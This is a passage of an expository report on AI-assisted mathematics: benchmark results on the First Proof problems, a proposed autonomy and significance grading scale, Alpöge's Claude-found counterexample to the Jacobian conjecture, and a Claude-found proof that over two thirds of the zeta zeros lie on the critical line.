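| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
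| October | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

ProofCouncil, built by an academic team, is a harness, which is software that calls models many times and checks their work. It did better than a single call to OpenAI's model in both rounds, but cost about 27 times as much in June and 52 times as much in October. In June, a technical failure left it with no output for one problem. MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra but solved fewer problems than Astra did alone, so more software does not always help. Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems.

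The problems changed between rounds, so the rise in scores is only a rough measure of progress. But the October systems collectively solved all ten problems without human help during the test.

### A question about weighted sums

One June problem is simple enough to show which parts of a machine's solution were new. Take some weights that add up to 1, and include each weight independently with probability p. On average, the included weights add up to p. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov asked for which values of p the chance of reaching at least p is itself at least p, whatever the weights are:

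Pr(included weight ≥ p) ≥ p

The inequality fails for p between 1/2 and 1. With two weights of 1/2, both must be included, and the chance of that is p², which is less than p. It also fails between 1/3 and 1/2. With three weights of 1/3, at least two must be included, and at p = 0.4 the chance of that is only 0.352.

A colouring argument proves the inequality when p = 1/k for a whole number k:

1. Give each weight one of k colours at random. The weights of any one colour then behave like the included weights in the question.
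2. The k colours share a total weight of 1, so at least one colour has a weight of at least 1/k.
3. All the colours are equally likely to be that one, so a given colour has a weight of at least 1/k with probability at least 1/k.

ProofCouncil proved this case and the case p = 2/k for k ≥ 6, where the included weights correspond to two of the k colours. If k is even, 2/k reduces to a case already covered, so the additional values are 2/7, 2/9 and so on. The referees thought this family of results was new.

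Milojević and Sudakov went further by connecting the problem to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. According to the conjecture, if n numbers have a nonnegative sum and n is at least 4j, then at least a fraction j/n of all groups of j numbers also have a nonnegative sum. To apply it, they colour the weights with n colours and subtract 1/n from the total weight of each colour. The resulting numbers add up to zero, and a group of j colours has a nonnegative sum exactly when its weight is at least j/n. The conjecture would therefore prove the inequality for p = j/n. Alexey Pokrovskiy had proved a weaker form, which settles the question for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

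ProofCouncil reached a colouring criterion that is almost the same as the conjecture but did not recognise the connection. If it had, it could have found and used Pokrovskiy's theorem. Milojević and Sudakov considered this link the most important part of their own proof. The omission is surprising because language models are supposed to be good at connecting distant parts of the literature. ProofCouncil's basic colouring method was standard, since Noga Alon and three co-authors had published a version of it, but the extension to 2/k appears to be new. Neither solution settles the whole question, because the inequality may hold for every p up to 1/3.

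In another June problem, the systems relied much more on published work. Richard Schwartz had recently proved that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band, a loop with a half-twist. For First Proof, Schwartz asked for a similar theorem about a different class of maps, so that no system could simply cite the published one. Three systems found the unpublished answer by translating Schwartz's proof, so most of their method was already published. ProofCouncil followed Schwartz's paper line by line in places and reused its labels without citing it.

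ProofCouncil did better on a problem about a heat equation with random noise, which had taken its contributors four to five weeks. It proved that the system described by the equation cannot have more than one long-run distribution. To do this, it used a published lemma by Khoa Lê differently from the contributors and proved a stronger intermediate result. The rest of the argument was classical, so the proof recombined known ideas, but all three referees rated it correct and novel. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, working alone, got the same problem wrong because it misquoted a theorem at the crucial point.

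### Grading autonomy and significance

A count of correct answers does not show how much a result matters or what people contributed to it. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* proposes grading each result by a letter for autonomy and a number for significance:

- H: people produced the core mathematics, and the AI's part was minor.
- C: people and AI both made essential contributions.
- A: the AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

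The numbers run from 0 to 4. A level 0 result is suitable for a contest or a student exercise, and a level 1 result is new but too minor for a research paper. Level 2 is publishable in a respectable journal, level 3 belongs in one of the five leading general journals, and level 4 is a landmark of its generation. In February, the team knew of no autonomous result near level 3. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which Gowers thought worthy of the *Annals*, would probably qualify as A3.

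The team graded one of its own results A2. It concerns eigenweights, which are constants in a formula in arithmetic geometry. Tony Feng, Zhiwei Yun and Wei Zhang had calculated some of them but did not know how to find them all. The other result, graded C2, concerns independent sets, which are sets of points in a network with no two directly linked. Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo wanted lower bounds for weighted counts of such sets, and then for the harder version described in the table, which has two interacting types of particle.

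| | Eigenweights (A2) | Independent sets (C2) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The mathematicians | Lee and Seo |
| Approach | Aletheia | Aletheia |
| Decisive step | Aletheia, using methods from algebraic combinatorics | Aletheia, which suggested "dual sets" and several key lemmas |
| Checking | Aletheia's checker, then people | Lee and Seo, who also completed the proof |
| Explanation | A human author | Lee and Seo |

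Aletheia supplied the strategy and people worked out the details, the reverse of the usual arrangement, but the letter C does not show this. The team therefore published "human–AI interaction cards", which list the main prompts and responses in order and link to the full text. The eigenweights card has three requests, one for each family of groups, all with correct solutions. The card for independent sets shows that Lee and Seo devised simpler proofs from Aletheia's outline.

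These cards let readers check an A or a C, but they leave out the problems on which the system failed. The eigenweights and independent-set papers came from a broader set of trials, in which Aletheia made no progress on most problems. The team acknowledges that Level 2 covers everything from minor papers to very influential ones.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* describes the eigenweights result as a conceptual discovery. The team is more cautious and attributes its successes to clever technical manipulation or broad knowledge rather than "genuine creativity". That caution seems justified here, because the card lists established tools, such as Schur polynomials and the Murnaghan–Nakayama rule. Feng, Yun and Zhang lacked familiarity with the field those tools came from.

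Other scales define autonomy differently. At the highest level of autonomy in *The Agentic Researcher*, a person still provides an idea and a research plan, which the AI carries out for hours or days. Such work could rate H, C or A on the DeepMind scale, depending on how much of the mathematics was in the plan. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) points out that autonomy also depends on how much mathematics a system starts with. A system that rediscovered known theorems from the axioms alone would be autonomous in a sense that no First Proof entrant is.

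### Questions and theories that people supplied

First Proof begins after someone has chosen a question and defined its terms. The organisers regard this earlier work as at least as important as proving theorems, but have no concrete proposal for testing it. Their example is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a question about three-dimensional spaces. The proof relied on William Thurston's new way of thinking about geometric objects and on a process Richard Hamilton had invented for changing their shape. A test with a 24-hour limit cannot show whether a system could develop such ideas over many years.

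In June, Sucharit Sarkar asked whether a certain kind of space, built from ways of pairing up letters in a word, can always be shrunk to a point. All four systems correctly answered no. Sarkar and two co-authors had spent only a few hours on the question, but Sarkar wrote that the novelty was in the definition of the space. The systems received that definition as part of the problem, so their success does not show whether any of them could have invented it or seen why it would be useful.

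## The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is far more famous than any First Proof question, and three short polynomials were enough to refute it. It concerns when formulas made of polynomials can be undone by other polynomials. The Czech mathematician Ludwig Kraus proposed a version for two variables in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller stated the general form in 1939. On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables. Alpöge had used Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released about six weeks earlier.

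### Maps that polynomials can undo

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and outputs a list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, the map

F(x, y) = (x + (x + y)², y − (x + y)²)

sends (1, 2) to (10, −7). To undo it, call the outputs u and v. The squares cancel when we add the outputs, so u + v = x + y, and therefore

x = u − (u + v)²  and  y = v + (u + v)²

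For (10, −7), u + v is 3, and the formulas return 1 and 2. The formulas are also polynomials, so F has a polynomial inverse.

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around a point. To calculate it, we find how fast each output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. With s = x + y, the four rates for F are

```
1 + 2s      2s
 −2s      1 − 2s
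```

The determinant is the product of the main diagonal minus the product of the other diagonal, (1 + 2s)(1 − 2s) − (2s)(−2s) = 1 − 4s² + 4s² = 1, so F preserves area everywhere.

Any polynomial map with a polynomial inverse has a constant Jacobian determinant. Applying the map and then its inverse returns every point to where it started, so their determinants multiply to 1, and two polynomials can multiply to 1 only if both are constant. The Jacobian conjecture states the converse, that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse.

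The conjecture seemed plausible because a nonzero determinant means that no two points within a small enough region have the same image, so any failure must involve points that are further apart. In one variable, the determinant is the slope, and a polynomial with a constant nonzero slope is a straight line, which is easy to undo. Gao (2026) recounts other partial results in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*. Stuart Wang proved the conjecture for polynomials of degree at most 2 in any number of variables, and Tzuong-Tsieng Moh verified it for two variables up to degree 100.

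Specialists were less confident in the conjecture for more than two variables. Edward Formanek wrote in 2011 that there was strong evidence for the two-variable conjecture but not for the general one. Looking for a counterexample in three variables was therefore a more obvious step than looking for one to the unit distance conjecture, which almost everyone believed.

### Three points with the same image

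Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives Alpöge's map in full. With inputs x, y and z, its three outputs are

P = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

Q = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

R = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). An inverse would have to send that point back to all three, so none exists.

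The first point is easy to check. At the second, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. This gives

P = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

Q = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

R = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The determinant takes longer because it involves nine rates of change. Where x = 0, however, they are simply

```
3yz + 7y³     8y     1
3z + 12y²      1     0
    2          0     0
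```

and the determinant is −(1 × 1 × 2) = −2, whatever y and z are. Elsewhere many more terms appear and cancel, which a computer algebra program can confirm in moments.

A factorization also shows that the map has no polynomial inverse, without finding any special points. Van den Essen (2026) points out in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that R factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z). If the map had a polynomial inverse, substituting it into R would give a single variable that is also a product of two nonconstant polynomials, which is impossible.

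Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that someone had already checked the result in Lean by the time he woke up the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it separately in Isabelle, another proof-checking system. These checks add less than they would for a long proof, since anyone can repeat the calculation.

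The conjecture is now known to be false for three or more variables, because the three-variable counterexample can be extended to any higher dimension by adding variables that the map leaves unchanged. It remains open for two variables. Arne Magnus proved that if a two-variable map has a nonzero constant Jacobian determinant and one of its polynomials has prime degree, then the map has a polynomial inverse. This rules out x + x²y, the simplest two-variable relative of R, as a component of a counterexample, because its degree, 3, is prime.

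### What Alpöge and Anthropic disclosed

Alpöge announced the result in a post on X that began "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false". According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Alpöge thanked Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, for asking about the conjecture, and Fable for "working during the world cup final". So people chose the problem. The post included the map but not the reasoning that led to it, and Alpöge did not respond when Roytburg asked for comment.

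In a footnote to a later post about the Riemann zeta function, Anthropic wrote that Claude's prompt for the Jacobian conjecture had included encouragement. It was similar to the messages in the zeta function project, which were mostly variants of "keep going" or "believe in yourself". Anthropic did not say in the footnote whether the prompt also contained mathematical suggestions.

Neither account gives the approach, the running time or the number of failed attempts. The mention of the football final suggests that Fable worked for some part of that afternoon, but Alpöge could have started earlier or tried on other days. According to Roytburg, Alpöge had spent a decade using algorithms on problems of this kind, and so had the expertise to guide the model. Readers therefore cannot tell who supplied the approach, and the only evidence that Fable found the decisive step is Alpöge's brief acknowledgement.

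A forum post, *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, lists hints for getting Fable to find the counterexample again. The writer, who is not a mathematician, recommends working in three dimensions and looking for a map that sends three points to each typical image. They also suggest avoiding the standard reductions, which lower the degree by adding variables and would turn a simple counterexample into a complicated one. The writer already knew the answer, so a successful rerun with these hints cannot show that Fable needed them the first time.

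Researchers could learn more by comparing repeated runs with and without each hint, as in the domino example. Anthropic released Fable 5 before the announcement, so that version could not have learned the map in training, but it would have to run without web access.

### A draft that was already online

There is also a dispute about whether the model drew on unpublished work. *On endomorphisms of affine spaces and the Jacobian problem* (Vasiu, 2026), written with Alexander Borisov and Ofer Gabber, studies versions of the conjecture in number systems where p copies of 1 add up to 0, for some prime p. An unfinished draft had gone online in January 2025 without Vasiu's knowledge. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quoted Vasiu's statement that, as he understood it, the draft became input for AI models 18 months later.

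Taken literally, that would be July 2026, after Fable 5's release, so the model could have read the draft only by searching the web. But the file had been public all along, and Anthropic could have collected it for training much earlier. Vasiu also mentions a 37-page document in which an AI, when prompted, explained how the draft related to another AI-written paper on the counterexample. That is weak evidence of borrowing, because a model asked for a connection will usually offer one. Alpöge has said that Borisov, Gabber and Vasiu deserve credit to the extent that such a connection is plausible. A transcript might show whether Fable opened the file, but not whether the draft influenced its training.

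### From a formula to an explanation

Mathew told Roytburg that one can check the counterexample, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Andrew Blumberg, a Columbia mathematician and one of the First Proof organisers, made a similar complaint. Smithsonian Magazine reports that he thought Smale had put the conjecture on his 1998 list of major problems because solving it would teach mathematicians something, whereas the counterexample mostly showed that there are "a lot of polynomials".

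The map looks like an accident when written out as a formula. Tao notes that its highest degree is 7, so the determinant could have had degree 18, with 1,329 nonconstant coefficients. All of them are zero, although a polynomial of degree 7 in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao concluded that a brute-force search was very unlikely to find such a map.

An explanation appeared within a day. As *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) recounts, Andy Jiang posted a geometric description of the map, which Jiang had also found using AI. Tao then rewrote it with as little algebraic geometry as possible. It starts from multiplication of polynomials in two letters, s and t:

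1. A typical cubic f·s³ + g·s²t + h·st² + i·t³ is a product of three linear factors. Call one of them L and the product of the other two Q. There are three ways to choose L, so three different pairs (L, Q) have the same product.
2. Doubling L and halving Q also leaves the product unchanged. To remove this freedom, Tao requires a quantity called the resultant to equal 1. This also guarantees that L and Q have no root in common.
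3. If L and Q change slightly, their roots move only slightly. Since L's root is separate from Q's, we can still tell which root of the new cubic belongs to L. Multiplication is therefore reversible near each pair, even though three distant pairs have the same product.
4. Keep only the cubics with g = 1. The pairs that remain form a three-dimensional space, and polynomial formulas match its points one-to-one with ordinary coordinates (x, y, z). In these coordinates, multiplication is Alpöge's map, with P = i, Q = 2h and R = 2f. (The output Q here is not the quadratic factor.)

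The three points from the earlier check now make sense. Their common image, (−1/4, 0, 0), corresponds to the cubic

s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2)

In Tao's coordinates, L = xs + (1 + xy)t. The first point gives L = t, the second gives s − t/2 and the third gives −(s + t/2), so each point corresponds to a different choice of factor.

The explanation is not quite complete. The space in step 4 has ordinary coordinates only when the fixed condition on the cubic is of a special type, such as g = 1. Tao verified this by calculation but had no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it.

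David Speyer found another description, which Gao develops. From a point outside a parabola, one can draw two tangent lines to the curve. For the cubic curve behind Alpöge's map, a typical point has three tangent lines, counting complex ones, which again makes the map three-to-one. The map that sweeps out these lines has zero determinant along the curve, where different lines merge, so it is not yet a counterexample. A further change of variables cancels the factor that causes this and moves the places where the lines would have merged off to infinity.

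Buzzard told Roytburg that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate the result from the idea. By that standard, mathematicians understood the counterexample within days. Mathew's complaint was fair when he made it, but it applied only until the counterexample was explained, and AI helped with the explanation too.

### Rebuilding the map by hand

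Van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to see how someone could have found the map without AI. The method is to make the simplest choice at every stage. Van den Essen took x + x²y + x³z as the third polynomial, because it factors, which rules out an inverse, and made the other two linear in z. The determinant is then a quadratic in z. Its z² and z coefficients must be zero, and the remaining term must be a nonzero constant.

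The first two conditions determine most of the map's form and leave three unknown numbers. The last condition requires one of them, λ, to satisfy 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0, so λ = −2/3, and the other two follow. The result is Alpöge's map with rescaled variables. A well-chosen form therefore leaves very little to search, so Tao's argument against brute force applies only to a search through arbitrary polynomials.

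This reconstruction benefits from hindsight, since Van den Essen knew that a counterexample existed in three dimensions and chose the third polynomial after a former student, Stefan Maubach, commented on the one in Alpöge's map. Still, it shows that no advanced tools were needed to refute a conjecture that had survived for decades. It also means that we cannot tell from the formula alone how Fable worked. The model could have started from cubics and their factors, or solved for coefficients in a well-chosen form without any geometric idea. The map is new to the field either way, but Fable would have had the insight that Jiang and Tao later described only in the first case.

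### Further counterexamples

The day after the announcement, Gallagher published a family of three-variable counterexamples that includes, for every d from 3 upwards, a map in which a typical point in the image has d preimages. Gao extended the tangent-line construction to higher dimensions and found examples in four and five variables that do not reduce to a smaller map with an extra variable left unchanged. Gao supplied the main idea, Claude Fable 5 assisted with the proofs and writing, and Codex helped with checking and revision.

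Other mathematicians used the counterexample to refute related conjectures. *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (2026) refutes a similar statement about maps formed from the rates of change of a single polynomial. In *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture*, De Bondt (2026) gives counterexamples to the Vanishing Conjecture, which Wenhua Zhao had shown to be equivalent to the Jacobian conjecture across all dimensions.

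De Bondt also constructed a counterexample of an especially simple type, in which each output is one of the variables plus the cube of a linear expression. Ludwik Drużkowski had shown in the 1980s that if the conjecture was false, some map of this type must be a counterexample. De Bondt's example has 90 variables, so the hint to avoid such reductions was probably good.

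## A result on the zeta function obtained with encouragement alone

Anthropic disclosed much more about its next mathematical result than about the Jacobian counterexample. On 10 August 2026, it announced that an unreleased Claude model had proved a theorem related to the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Jarred Sumner, the employee who ran the sessions, is not a mathematician and mostly sent the model encouragement.

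### The zeta function and the Riemann hypothesis

For a number s greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Leonhard Euler showed that the zeta function is also a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for each prime p. This works because every whole number splits into primes in exactly one way. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and used it to study how many primes lie below a given number.

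A zero is a value of s for which ζ(s) = 0. Some zeros are easy to find. They lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on, as Scientific American's *The Biggest Problem in Mathematics Is Finally a Step Closer* explains. All the others, called the nontrivial zeros, lie in the critical strip, where the real part of s is between 0 and 1. The critical line is the middle of the strip, where the real part is 1/2. The first zero above the real axis is at about 1/2 + 14.13i.

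The Riemann hypothesis states that every nontrivial zero lies on the critical line. Claude (2026) recounts in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* that Riemann thought this very likely but did not pursue a proof, because his paper did not need one.

To see the link with primes, take the von Mangoldt function Λ from the proof of problem 1196, which is log p at powers of a prime p and 0 elsewhere. Let ψ(x) be the sum of Λ(n) for all n up to x, which is a weighted count of primes and their powers. Then

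ψ(x) = x − Σ x^ρ / ρ + bounded terms

where the sum runs over the nontrivial zeros ρ. The main term, x, gives the average behaviour. Each zero with real part β adds a wave whose size grows like x^β. For x = 10¹², x^β is a million if β is 1/2, but about 63 billion if β is 0.9. Zeros off the line come in pairs, one on each side at the same height, so one of each pair always has β above 1/2. The hypothesis therefore means that the primes stray from their average as little as possible. (A weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, only keeps all the zeros to the left of some vertical line short of 1.)

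There are 29 nontrivial zeros with heights (imaginary parts) between 0 and 100, all on the line. Since there are infinitely many in total, mathematicians tried to prove that at least some fixed share of the zeros up to height T lie on the line as T grows. Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, gives the history:

| Year | Mathematicians | Proven share on the critical line |
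|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Hardy | Infinitely many zeros, but no fixed share |
| 1942 | Selberg | Some positive share |
| 1974 | Levinson | 1/3 |
| 1989 | Conrey | 2/5 |
| 2020 | Pratt, Robles, Zaharescu and Zeindler | 5/12, or 41.6 percent |

Selberg introduced mollifiers, finite sums that are multiplied by the zeta function to even out its size. Levinson found a more efficient way to use them, and the later records came from refining his method.

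### Two sessions of mostly failed ideas

Sumner asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. In the first session, in late July, the model tried about 650 ideas, and none worked. Alpöge and Furman (2026), in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, report that 106 of them survived hostile review by other copies of the model as consistent fragments, but none was even a partial proof. (Levent Alpöge had announced the Jacobian counterexample, and Ralph Furman is also a mathematician at Anthropic.)

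About ten days later, Sumner told Claude to resume and take "a big leap of faith" in its abilities. A coordinating copy of the model read the list of survivors and sorted them into known theorems, statements equivalent to the hypothesis, finite numerical checks and near-tautologies. It replied that this was "not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder". After more encouragement, it began launching subagents.

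Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude wrote from the session's logs, accounts for all 60 subagents:

| What the subagents turned out to be for | Number |
|---|---|
| Finding one of the two key steps | 2 |
| Attempts at the hypothesis that failed or went unused | 30 |
| Work useful to the paper but not to the main proof | 6 |
| Other results and tools | 7 |
| Refereeing and re-deriving claims | 13 |
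| Writing the paper and searching the literature | 2 |

The coordinator told nearly all the research subagents to test their ideas on functions that resemble the zeta function but have zeros off the line. An argument that would also prove the hypothesis for those functions must contain a mistake. Most attempts failed because their first substantial step was equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

One useful failure came from a subagent that tried to construct a space in which a certain quadratic expression could never be negative, which would have proved the hypothesis. The subagent found that a related expression was often negative. Twelve hours later, Sumner asked for "more ideas and directions". The coordinator proposed counting the negative directions, since the count might give an upper limit on the number of zeros off the line. It assigned the task to a subagent called E2.

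Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* reproduces the documents E2 wrote. After 50 minutes, E2 argued that the proposed method gave no information because the count would be zero in every range it could compute. Ninety minutes later, it counted the positive directions instead and wrote out an argument that at least half of the zeros lie on the critical line.

### From pairs of zeros to a matrix

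The proof does not use mollifiers. It builds on a 1973 argument by Hugh Montgomery, who assumed the Riemann hypothesis and asked how many zeros are simple. A zero has multiplicity m if m zeros coincide there, and it is simple if m = 1. Montgomery gave each pair of zeros a weight, which in the basic version is

(sin u / u)², where u = ½ (difference in height) × log T

The weight is 1 if the two zeros coincide. For N zeros, counted with multiplicity, the weights of all the pairs add up to about 4N/3, a total that can be calculated from the primes.

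If every zero is on the line, no weight is negative, so the coinciding pairs contribute at most 4N/3. A zero of multiplicity m accounts for m² of these pairs. Since m² is at least 2m, except that it is 2m − 1 when m = 1, the coinciding pairs number at least 2N − S, where S is the number of simple zeros. Therefore

S ≥ 2N − 4N/3 = 2N/3

For zeros off the line, u is complex and a weight can be negative, so this step fails. Farzad Aryan, and then Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, showed that the total is about 4N/3 even without the hypothesis. Goldston and Suriajaya showed that if all the zeros lie extremely close to the line, at least two thirds of them are simple and on it. They also asked what would follow if the hypothesis could be removed from Montgomery's proof.

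Claude's argument replaces the separate weights with one large symmetric matrix. Such a matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions by amounts called eigenvalues, which can be positive or negative. A formula of André Weil's, which generalises the one for ψ(x), gives the matrix in terms of either the zeros or the primes. Calculating it from the primes shows that the eigenvalues add up to about N and their squares add up to about 4N/3. Calculating it from the zeros shows that each distinct zero on the line adds at most one positive eigenvalue, and each pair off the line adds at most one positive and one negative.

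E2 combined these facts as follows:

1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, there are at least N² / (4N/3) = 3N/4 positive eigenvalues.
2. If there are s distinct zeros on the line and p pairs off it, then s + p ≥ 3N/4.
3. Each pair contains two zeros, so s + 2p ≤ N.
4. Doubling the first inequality and subtracting the second gives s ≥ N/2.

A second subagent, which the logs call E2-pairs, found a stronger inequality. Let P be a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues and Q one with at most b positive eigenvalues. Then

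rank P ≥ 2 tr P + 4 tr Q − 4b − ‖P + Q‖²

The rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, tr is the sum of the eigenvalues, and ‖P + Q‖² is the sum of the squares of the eigenvalues of P + Q. Let P be the part of the matrix that comes from simple zeros on the line, and Q the rest. The rank of P is at most the number of those zeros. Also, tr P + 2b is at most N, because every multiple zero or off-line pair uses up at least two of the N zeros. Ignoring small errors, the right side is therefore

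4N − 2(tr P + 2b) − 4N/3 ≥ 4N − 2N − 4N/3 = 2N/3

So at least two thirds of the zeros are simple and on the line. E2-pairs had applied the inequality to all the zeros on the line, and copies of Claude that refereed the draft noticed that it also worked for the simple zeros alone. Choosing better functions to build the matrix lowers 4/3 to about 1.3275, which raises the share to 67.25 percent.

### Why the method cannot prove the hypothesis

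The argument uses only a few facts about the matrix, and other arrangements of zeros would also fit them. For example, two thirds of the zeros could be simple and on the line, while the rest form N/6 pairs just off it, each contributing an eigenvalue close to 2. The eigenvalues would then add up to 2N/3 + 2N/6 = N and their squares to 2N/3 + 4N/6 = 4N/3, as required. Alpöge and Furman report that no argument using only this kind of information can reach more than about 68.2 percent. *More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) later reached 67.35 percent.

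Even a proof that 100 percent of the zeros lie on the line would not have settled the Riemann hypothesis. Non-squares make up 100 percent of whole numbers in the limit, yet there are infinitely many perfect squares, and zeros off the line could be rare in the same way. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, James Maynard of the University of Oxford said there was "no pathway for any of these approaches" to settle the hypothesis, even on a very optimistic view.

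The record was short-lived, because in November Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, that every zero lies on the line. Better bounds now apply to simple zeros too. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (Xu, 2026) notes that mathematicians proved in 2013, assuming the hypothesis, that at least 70.4 percent of zeros are simple, and raises this to 71.3 percent.

### How new the step was

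Maynard thought that the problem needed "a new real idea" and that Claude's result seemed to provide one. Lamzouri's paper helps to identify that idea. Earlier researchers had tried to rescue Montgomery's argument by finding a weight that was nonnegative wherever the zeros were. Lamzouri points out that the only such weight is a constant, which is useless. The solution was to prove an inequality about all the weights together, without requiring each one to be nonnegative.

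Lamzouri found Claude's proof "technically intricate" and its main mechanism hard to see. The new proof, dated 9 September, replaces the matrix with a single inequality:

number of simple zeros on the line ≥ 2N − (sum of the weights over all pairs)

This is Montgomery's inequality, except that it counts only simple zeros on the critical line and does not assume the Riemann hypothesis. Lamzouri also used the method to prove that at least 88.76 percent of the zeros are simple, on the critical line, or both, which Claude's paper had not stated. In this case, a specialist took about a month to digest the paper and proved new theorems in the process.

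Most of the ingredients were old. Enrico Bombieri had shown in 2000 that negative eigenvalues count the pairs of zeros off the critical line. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, asked whether mathematicians could have found the result then, and proved the same bound from Bombieri's paper and one by Ram Murty and Alexandru Zaharescu. All three mathematicians were at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in spring 2000, when Bombieri lectured on his work and Murty and Zaharescu finished theirs.

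Ye knew which papers to combine and what bound to expect, so the reconstruction does not show that the step was obvious in 2000. The reconstruction also needs a short inequality about eigenvalues that is not part of the two older methods. Still, it supports describing Claude's proof as a recombination that was new to the field and whose decisive step was one elementary inequality. Alpöge and Furman knew of no earlier work that had used the rank and the positive eigenvalues together with Montgomery's total.

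### What Sumner's messages contributed

Besides encouragement, Sumner offered three mathematical suggestions, according to Anthropic's longer account, which is based on the logs. One was to look for a link between the stability of polynomials and a theorem from statistical physics. The coordinator gave each suggestion to a subagent. Two produced nothing useful and the third only reproduced known results, so the proof used no mathematics from Sumner.

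Some of the messages did steer the search. Sumner chose the Riemann hypothesis as the target, asked for new directions when almost everything had failed, and wrote "Push it to 2/3" while a subagent was already writing up the result for one half. That last message set a precise goal but gave the model little new information. Three minutes earlier, Sumner had asked the coordinator to guess the next request, and it guessed correctly. It could already identify two thirds as Montgomery's figure.

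The model began studying the share of zeros on the line without any suggestion from Sumner. Alpöge and Furman write that the search turned to this question only after E2's claim had passed its first reviews, but the logs show that the coordinator had already mentioned it in E2's instructions, as a valuable result to try for if the method worked. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that the result showed AI doing interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems".

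It is uncertain whether the encouragement itself mattered. Anthropic thinks it helped the model get past its initial doubts, and Barreto and Price had similarly found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told a problem was unsolved. Alpöge and Furman say that encouragement led to a broader search but could not replace checking, and they call the case "a sample of one". Researchers could repeat the sessions with a program that sends only the word "continue". If that worked equally well, Sumner's main contribution would have been the decision to keep using computing time after 650 failures.

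### What the experts added

The coordinator's first comment on E2's claim was "my prior is that it's wrong". It sent the argument to three subagents, each of which had to attack a different part without seeing the others' reports. One of them found a gap and proposed the repair that the final proof uses. After the second step, another referee was at least 99 percent confident in the new inequality but only about 40 percent confident in the two-thirds theorem. The theorem also depended on the calculation from the primes, which this referee treated as unexamined, although earlier referees had matched it to a published theorem. The coordinator concluded that the next reader should be a person.

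Alpöge and Furman then checked the argument independently, shortened it and explained how it related to earlier work. They also corrected a subagent's attribution of the unconditional version of Montgomery's calculation to Baluyot and colleagues, because Aryan had been the first to prove the case the argument needed. Brian Conrey, who had held the 1989 record, and Daniel Goldston, whose question the proof answered, read and commented on the manuscript.

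Eric Easley, another Anthropic employee, worked with Claude to translate the proof into Lean. The final statements use Mathlib's definition of the zeta function and rely only on Lean's standard axioms. Mathlib lacked two of the standard facts about matrices that the proof needs, so the project supplied them. The experts were important for making the result reliable and understandable, but they joined after Claude had found both key steps.

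### Persistence, scale and insight

The two sessions used 31 million output tokens in total. The first involved about a thousand short-lived agents and tried hundreds of separate ideas without success. According to the logs, nothing in the final proof came from that session's output, although the coordinator had read its list of ideas and may have picked up a cue from it. This suggests that the proof was not just a chance success after many attempts.

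The second session differed because later attempts used what earlier ones had found. E2 started from another subagent's failure, and E2-pairs started from E2's proof. Scale helped the system reach a promising object, but neither key step required thousands of attempts. At the two-thirds stage, the coordinator launched one subagent to improve the functions used to build the matrix and another to study the pairs off the line. The second subagent found the inequality in about three hours.

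Both successful subagents also departed from their instructions. The coordinator had told E2 to count negative eigenvalues. It had told E2-pairs that sums of higher powers of the eigenvalues were the most promising route, and had dismissed a simpler inequality related to the one that worked. Another subagent, given only the statement of the inequality that worked, proved it in under two minutes. The hard part was therefore thinking of the right statement, and any insight lay in that step.

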